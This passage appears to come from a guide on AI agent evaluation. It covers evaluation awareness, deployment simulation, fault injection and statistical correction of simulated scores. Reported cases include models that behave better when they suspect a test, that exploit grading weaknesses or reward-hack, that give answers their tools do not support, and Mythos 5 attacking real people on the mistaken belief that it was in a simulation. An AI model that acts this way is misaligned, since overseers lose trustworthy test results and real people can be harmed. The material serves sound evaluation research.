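None of these rates measures the second factor, *b* − *a*. The most direct way to measure it is to change what the model believes without changing the task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) did this with a task that contained a deliberately tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the earlier Fable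 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

peralice calls the result very tentative, since it covers one task and a couple of days' work. On an ordinary coding task with no planted shortcut, Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in the grading. The improvement may therefore be limited to tests that look like tests.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity instead of its instructions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's attempt to do this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic weakened the internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model voiced suspicion less often and misbehaved more. Suspicion may therefore have been improving its behaviour, although weakening those patterns could also have had other effects.

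Anthropic had a language model check Mythos 5.2's internal activity for signs that it recognised tests. The language model judged that recognition had shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing on whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the safety results even roughly.

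Some of the best evidence suggests that tests can err toward pessimism instead. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, both in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six made the right decision less often in the tests, so the tests understated how safely the models behaved in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. True and false descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

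The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the test's purpose. A model that mistakes a safety test for a skill test may push past a warning to finish the job. If so, the model's belief about what the test rewards is the important factor, and peralice's added sentence may have worked because it identified behaviour as what was being tested.

A model may also do harm because it believes it is in a simulation. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm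 real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Better training and better recognition of tests would produce the same improvement in test results.

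### Replaying real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method, Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Language-model graders count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

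Generating only one reply avoids the usual problem with replayed conversations, which is that the user wrote the later messages in response to a different model. The method can't show how a model's mistakes build up over several turns, but early experiments with more turns did not improve the forecasts.

GPT-5.2 could hardly tell the replayed conversations from real ones. The separate copy classed 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. This puts *u* − *v* in the formula above close to zero, so even a model that behaves much better when it suspects a test would get little improvement in its test results from doing so.

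The forecasts were useful but uneven. Across several GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Williams and colleagues also looked at 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

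For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, that every rate of misbehaviour would stay the same as with the previous model. The simple forecast did about as well overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more for 11 kinds, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about, and the simulation was closer for 8 of these.

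The simulation's largest error was optimistic. It predicted that a form of reward hacking would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software that ran the replay and the software that serves real users. If the two had matched, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test built from real conversations can still be unrealistic if the tools around them behave differently.

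Agents that use many tools make this harder, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, a language model simulated the tools' responses. It could consult the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up earlier tool responses and read some live services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is close to chance. The simulated sessions therefore look real, but the tests of simulated tools described earlier showed that a convincing reply from a tool can still hide an incorrect change to the records.

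Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the method still identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The forecasts will usually miss very rare failures, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI also uses the same graders before and after release, so the forecasts are accurate only in predicting what those graders will find. If the graders can't detect some kind of misbehaviour, it will be missing from both the forecast and the later count, and the forecast will still look accurate.

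## How to build harder tests and correct their scores

OpenAI could check its simulated forecasts against real conversations after release. A smaller company can do something similar by making its simulation harder, running a few tasks for real to measure the remaining error, and giving the agent real work gradually. This section uses an invented example, with invented figures, of an agent that orders stock for a kitchenware shop.

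In each task, the agent must restock one product that is running low. It reads the stock count and recent sales, compares suppliers' prices and places an order before the supplier's daily cut-off. It succeeds if a sensible quantity arrives only once, at the agreed price. In the developer's harness, the agent passes 91% of tasks.

### List what the harness assumes

The developer starts by writing down each assumption, its probable effect on the score, and a way to check it.

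| Assumption in the harness | Likely effect on the score | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' systems always reply | Too high | Count errors and timeouts in the log of supplier calls |
| The stock count is right | Too high | Count 50 products by hand |
| Prices and counts stay the same while the agent reasons | Too high | Measure how often they change between reading and ordering |
| Nobody else orders stock | Too high | Count products that two people ordered in the same week |
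| Suppliers never run out | Too high | Count orders that suppliers cut or refused |
| Every supplier's message is honest | Too high | Ask staff to try to trick the agent |
| The simulated sales rep answers clearly | Usually too high | Have people play the rep in a sample of tasks |
| The developer chose this agent for its score | Too high | Score it once on new tasks |
| The agent can't consult the shop's buyer | Too low | Count how often new staff ask, and what the answers fix |
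| Nobody can correct an order later | Too low | Count orders that staff amend before delivery |
| Only one quantity is correct | Too low | Have the buyer review a sample of passes and failures |

The middle column is a guess until somebody does the check. The list will also be incomplete, so the developer should show it to someone who orders stock for a living. Liu and colleagues' four categories (observation, action, the world's response and reward) are also useful for finding missing items.

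Some of these checks are harder than they look. Li and colleagues found that researchers have good methods for checking whether a simulated environment works correctly, but have done much less work on checking whether it resembles the real one. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested three existing sets of checks on a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others. All three missed the bias, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. A developer comparing two agents should therefore run both with people, not just check that the simulated rep sounds human.

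### Add the missing hazards one at a time

Engineers call it fault injection when they make part of a system fail on purpose to see how the rest copes. For an agent, this takes a few lines of code around each tool:

```
def call(tool, args):
    u = random()
    if u < p_lost_request:
        return "timeout"            # the order was never placed
    result = tool(args)
    if u < p_lost_request + p_lost_reply:
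        return "timeout"            # the order was placed
    return result
```

The agent sees the same message in both cases, so the grader has to check the simulated supplier's order book, rather than the agent's log, for missing and duplicate orders.

Xu (2026) graded this way in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, using a record of completed actions kept separate from the log of the software running the agent. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, each of three simple set-ups repeated an action 117 times, while a set-up with full safeguards never did. Another set-up, which prevented duplicates but didn't check the outside system after a crash, also repeated nothing. But in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. The set-up with full safeguards completed about a seventh as many actions per second as the least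 protected one. Xu replayed stored model responses, so these results describe the software around an agent and not a model's judgement.

#### How much scores fall

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, made one chosen tool fail in each of 400 tasks. The tool either returned an error message or silently returned wrong data, such as a negative stock count. The failure affected either one call or every call to that tool. They also tried a prompt that warned the agent about failures. The table gives the success rates of two models:

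| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.3% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| Error message, one call | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Error message, every call | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong data, one call | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong data, every call | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Wrong data did by far the most harm because the agents tended to trust it. A warning of a sentence or two recovered a good part of the loss and did little harm when nothing failed.

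*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on tasks altered by removing, adding or falsifying one piece of information at a time. A language model checked that each altered task still had a solution. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on professional tasks such as banking and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on tasks that use many software tools. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score on the unaltered professional tasks (88.0), so a buyer who saw only those scores would have chosen it, but it fell to 47.0 on the altered ones and ranked seventh. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and ranked first. Each set had only 25 original tasks, so the unaltered scores could easily be off by several points, but an error of that size can't explain DeepSeek's 41-point drop.

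#### Where the rates should come from

In both studies every altered run contained a problem, so the drops are not forecasts. If a hazard occurs in a share *q* of real tasks, and the agent scores *S*<sub>0</sub> without it and *S*<sub>1</sub> with it, the expected score is

$$S = (1-q)\,S_0 + q\,S_1$$

When one call silently returned wrong data, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 77.0% to 5.8%. Its overall score would fall by only 0.7 points if this happened in 1% of tasks, and by about 7 points if it happened in 10%.

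A log usually gives the failure rate per call, which understates the share of tasks affected. If 2% of calls fail and a task takes 12 calls, about 22% of tasks contain at least one failure.

Bug reports are a poor substitute for logs. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their mix of faults on 57,240 public discussion threads about tool software. These faults lowered the average task score of agents built on two open models from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But people seldom report a fault that disappears when they try again, and 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent. The threads also show only how common each fault is relative to the others, not how often a call fails. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix a stress profile.

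Temporary faults do much less damage than lasting ones. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls failed, but many of the faults were brief timeouts or temporary usage limits. Success fell by 7.5% for the simpler of two agent designs and by 10% for the other. The simpler design recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered. The tests used older models and fairly easy tasks. The shop can use public lists to decide which kinds of fault to simulate, but it needs its own logs to determine how often each should occur.

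The developer of the stock agent adds five hazards in turn and runs the same 1,000 tasks after each addition:

| Hazard added | Rate in the shop's records | Score with this and all earlier hazards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 91% |
| Failed supplier calls | 2% of calls | 88% |
| Prices that change while the agent reasons | 5% of tasks | 86% |
| Staff who order the same product | 6% of tasks | 83% |
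| Other shops that buy the last of a supplier's stock | 8% of tasks | 79% |
| Fraudulent emails from "suppliers" | 2% of tasks | 78% |

The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the rows, because a task that a failed call has already ruined can't fail again when a rival takes the stock. To measure how much a single hazard lowers the score, the developer can also remove it from the complete harness and leave the other four in.

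The last drop is one point, which could be chance. If 100 of the 1,000 tasks change their result from one run to the next, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1 point. For a rare hazard, it is better to put a fraudulent email in each of a few hundred tasks, measure *S*<sub>1</sub>, and apply the formula. The emails should come from an adaptive attacker.

After a repair, the developer should inject the same fault again. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that automates this step.

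#### Hazards that make a test unfair

An invented hazard can make a test too harsh. If the harness changes a stock count from 4 to 40 and gives the agent no way to notice, even a perfect buyer would fail. A forecast of the agent's success rate should include this hazard if the shop's real records contain such errors, but the resulting failures don't measure the agent's competence.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added false information to τ-bench's simulated shop and airline, such as a report that a flight change had succeeded when it hadn't. It used only cases where the agent could have found evidence of the error before relying on it. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and saw evidence against it at some point, but in 27 of them it saw the evidence only after first using the information. A developer who reported that the agent had ignored the evidence in all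 44 runs would be wrong about those 27, although the agent could still have checked earlier. The repair also differs, because an agent that doesn't look for evidence needs an instruction to check, while one that sees the evidence and carries on anyway has a worse problem.

Faults can also make a test too lenient if the grader doesn't check whether the tools support the agent's answer. In 27 of Iannillo and colleagues' 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no support from its tools. One agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Relying on memory is fine for unit conversions, but a stock agent should not pass if it makes up a sales figure when its tool fails.

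### Correct the score with paired trials

The harder harness still has unknown errors, so 78% may be too high or too low. To find out, the developer picks 60 real orders at random and runs the agent on each twice, once for real and once in a copy of that morning's records. The shop's buyer checks every real order before it goes out and stops the dangerous ones, which count as failures.

Let *f* be 1 if the agent passes a task in simulation and 0 if it fails, and let *Y* be the same for the real task. The true success rate is the average of *Y*, and

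$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y-f]$$

The developer can estimate the first average on the right cheaply, from *N* simulated tasks, and needs the *n* pairs only for the second:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. They developed it for problems such as classifying galaxies, where people have labelled a few images and a computer has predicted labels for many more. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies it to robots, using simulation results in place of the predicted labels. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, as long as the pairs and the simulated tasks are random samples of the same kind of work.

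Of the 60 paired tasks, the agent passes 46 in simulation and 38 for real. It passes 36 in both, 10 only in simulation and 2 only for real, and fails 12 in both. The mean difference is (38 − 46)/60, or −13.3 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 78 − 13.3 = 64.7%.

The differences are −1 ten times, +1 twice and 0 in the other 48 tasks. Their variance is 12/60 − 0.133², or 0.182. If the 1,000 simulated tasks are separate from the pairs, the standard error of the estimate is

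$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times 0.22}{1000}+\frac{0.182}{60}}\approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 points. This gives a 95% interval of about 54% to 76%, which excludes the simulated 78%. The 60 real trials alone would have given 63.3% with a standard error of 6.2 points. The simulation has therefore added as much precision as about 12 extra real trials. That is worth having if a real trial takes two weeks, but the developer who hoped that 1,000 simulated tasks would replace real ones will be disappointed.

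### Why the simulation must track individual tasks

The size of the gain depends on whether the same tasks succeed in simulation and in reality. Suppose the totals were again 46 and 38, but the two results had nothing to do with each other:

| | Simulation tracks real results | No relation |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 36 | 29 |
| Passed only in simulation | 10 | 17 |
| Passed only for real | 2 | 9 |
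| Failed both | 12 | 5 |
| Corrected estimate | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| Standard error | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |

With no relation, the correction is less precise than the 6.2 points from real trials alone. The reason is in the variance of the difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y-f) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(f) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)$$

Subtracting the simulated result, *f*, from the real result, *Y*, removes only the variation they share and adds noise, Var(*f*). *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) explains that, with a large number of simulated tasks, the method helps only if Var(*Y* − *f*) is smaller than Var(*Y*).

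This is a different requirement from ranking agents correctly. A simulator could give every agent the right success rate and still be wrong about which tasks each one passes. The high correlations that robotics researchers report across policies therefore don't show that a simulator will reduce the number of real trials needed.

*PPI++* (2023) reduces the risk by multiplying each simulated result by a weight λ. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight and the variance that results:

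$$\lambda = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

Here ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results over the paired tasks. For the stock agent, ρ is 0.56 and λ is 0.60. The estimate becomes 64.1% with a standard error of 5.2 points, about as precise as 85 real trials. A million more simulated tasks would lower the error only to 5.1 points, because the number of pairs now limits the precision. Halving the error of the real trials would require ρ to be about 0.87.

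The developer has to estimate λ from the same few pairs, and a bad estimate can make the weighted method less accurate than real trials alone. For normally distributed results, *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the method beats real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.13 for 60 pairs and 0.35 for ten. Passes and failures aren't normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide.

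Published savings vary widely with the correlation between simulated and real results, as the formula suggests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* reports that, with 60 paired trials of a robot arm, simulation saved more than 25% of real trials at a correlation of 0.72, more than 20% at 0.59, and none at −0.05. Luo and colleagues saved much more with self-driving cars. Their simulator reconstructed recorded drives, and its distances to the nearest vehicle at intersections had a correlation of 0.995 with the real ones, so 138 pairs could replace 807 real samples. For a walking robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulation saved nothing.

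Some of the mismatch is noise, which the developer can reduce. The robot-arm experimenters used the same random seed in both settings and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions. The stock agent's developer could likewise run each paired task 20 times in simulation and use the share of passes as *f*.

The correction has limits that more simulation can't remove. It gives an average, which can hide a rare disaster. If the agent places no tenfold order in 60 trials, the true rate could still be nearly 5%. Some trials are too dangerous to run at all. The buyer's approval makes the ordering trials safe, but it also prevents some of the trouble the agent would cause alone.

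### Betting on simulators that may be wrong

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) proposes a method that needs no pairs. Before each real trial, a program combines predictions from a collection of simulators that make different assumptions, then bets imaginary money on whether the result will be above or below the average so far. It bets more when the combined prediction is far from that average and the simulators predict little variation. After the trial, it gives more weight to the simulators that predicted well. The final estimate is an average of the real results, weighted by bet size.

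Suppose the stock agent's running average is 60%, the simulators predict 78%, and the program makes a cautious half-size bet that the result will be above 60%. It stakes 0.5 × 0.18/0.17, or about 0.52 of its money. If the order succeeds (a result of 1), the program's money grows by 21% (0.52 × 0.40). If the order fails, its money shrinks by 31%.

Mahboob and colleagues prove that the weighted average beats a plain average exactly when the reduction in variance exceeds the square of the bias that the betting introduces. The developer can't observe either quantity, but can track the wealth from the betting. If the simulators give no advantage, the chance of ending with 20 times the starting sum is at most 5%. Growing wealth is therefore evidence that the simulators are informative, though it doesn't give the probability that the weighted average is the better estimate.

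In a test with a real robot arm, most collections of simulators gave a smaller error than the plain average, especially in later trials, but a collection whose predictions all erred in the same direction didn't help. The bets shrink as the running average approaches the simulators' prediction, so later results count for less and the estimate tends to stay near that prediction. This is a serious weakness for the shop, because if every version of the harness omits the same obstacles, the estimate will be biased toward the same overoptimistic number. Paired trials measure that shared error directly, so the shop should prefer them when it can get them.

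### Deploy in stages

At an estimated 65%, the stock agent isn't ready to work alone. If the developer improves it and repeat tests give a score that the owner accepts, the next step is a shadow run. The agent receives live data and writes its orders, but the software holds them while the buyer places the shop's real orders. A second buyer then compares the two sets without knowing which is which, because an order that differs from the buyer's isn't necessarily worse.

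A shadow run tests the agent on today's prices, messages and delays rather than replaying old records. It can't show what the agent's actions would cause, because the agent's orders are held. Suppliers don't react to them, no request gets lost on its way out, and each morning's stock reflects the buyer's decisions rather than the agent's.

The owner then gives the agent 5% of real orders, about 20 a week. The software should assign them at random, since staff who hand over only the easy products will make the agent look better than it is. The software should also refuse any order above a fixed amount and check, as each order is placed, that nobody else has bought the same stock.

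The owner needs a rule for when to stop the agent, and should write it down before the first order. Suppose the owner will accept serious errors, such as double orders, in at most 2% of orders, and wants to notice if the rate is 6%. The software keeps a number *W* that starts at 1. It multiplies *W* by 0.06/0.02 = 3 after each serious error and by 0.94/0.98 ≈ 0.959 after each other order, and it stops the agent if *W* reaches 20. Three serious errors in the first 10 orders would be enough to stop the agent, as would four in the first 37.

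*W* works like the money in Mahboob and colleagues' bets. If the true rate is 2% or less, *W* doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The owner can therefore check *W* after every order, whereas someone who repeats an ordinary significance test every day will eventually get a false alarm. If the true rate is 6%, the rule takes about 127 orders on average to stop the agent, which means more than six weeks and seven or eight serious errors. Some errors, such as an order that could bankrupt the shop, should therefore stop the agent the first time they happen.

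A long good run pushes *W* close to zero, so the rule reacts slowly if the agent suddenly gets worse. The software should restart *W* at 1 whenever the developer changes the model or its instructions. Each restart carries a separate 5% chance of a false alarm.

Conflicts become more common as more agents work at once, so success with 5% of orders doesn't guarantee success with all of them. The owner should increase the share in steps and keep the stopping rule active throughout.

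### What to report with the score

A reader can't interpret the stock agent's 65% without knowing how the developer got it. The report could contain these entries:

| Item | Entry for the stock agent |
|---|---|
| Estimated real success rate | 65% (95% interval 54% to 76%) |
| Simulated scores | 91% in the original harness, 78% with five hazards |
| Paired results | 36 passed both, 10 only in simulation, 2 only for real, 12 failed both |
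| Choice of agent | Best of six versions, scored again on new tasks |
| Source of the hazard rates | Three months of the shop's logs |
| Chances to detect each fault | Whether the agent could see contrary evidence, and whether it did so in time |
| Known omissions | The agent can't consult the buyer (too low); suppliers never go bankrupt (too high) |
| Conditions of the real trials | A buyer approved every order |

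An average over hazards can hide tasks that fail under just one of them. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives a stricter measure, in which *s<sub>i,m</sub>* is 1 if the agent passes task *i* under hazard *m*:

$$\text{WorstSucc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_m s_{i,m}$$

A task counts as passed only if the agent passes it under every hazard, so the score falls as the developer adds hazards, even harmless ones. An agent that passes each run 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five of five runs only 59% of the time. The developer therefore has to report how many hazards the test included and how many times the agent attempted each task.

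Publishing the tasks themselves is riskier because other developers will tune their agents to a well-known hard test. An agent can learn that the first supplier call always fails or that the third email is always fraudulent, and its score then rises without the agent getting better at handling new faults. A developer can publish the method and a few examples, keep the scored tasks private, and draw new hazards for each round. Changing the hazards makes scores from different rounds harder to compare, so each round should also include an older agent, whose score will show whether the new tasks are easier.
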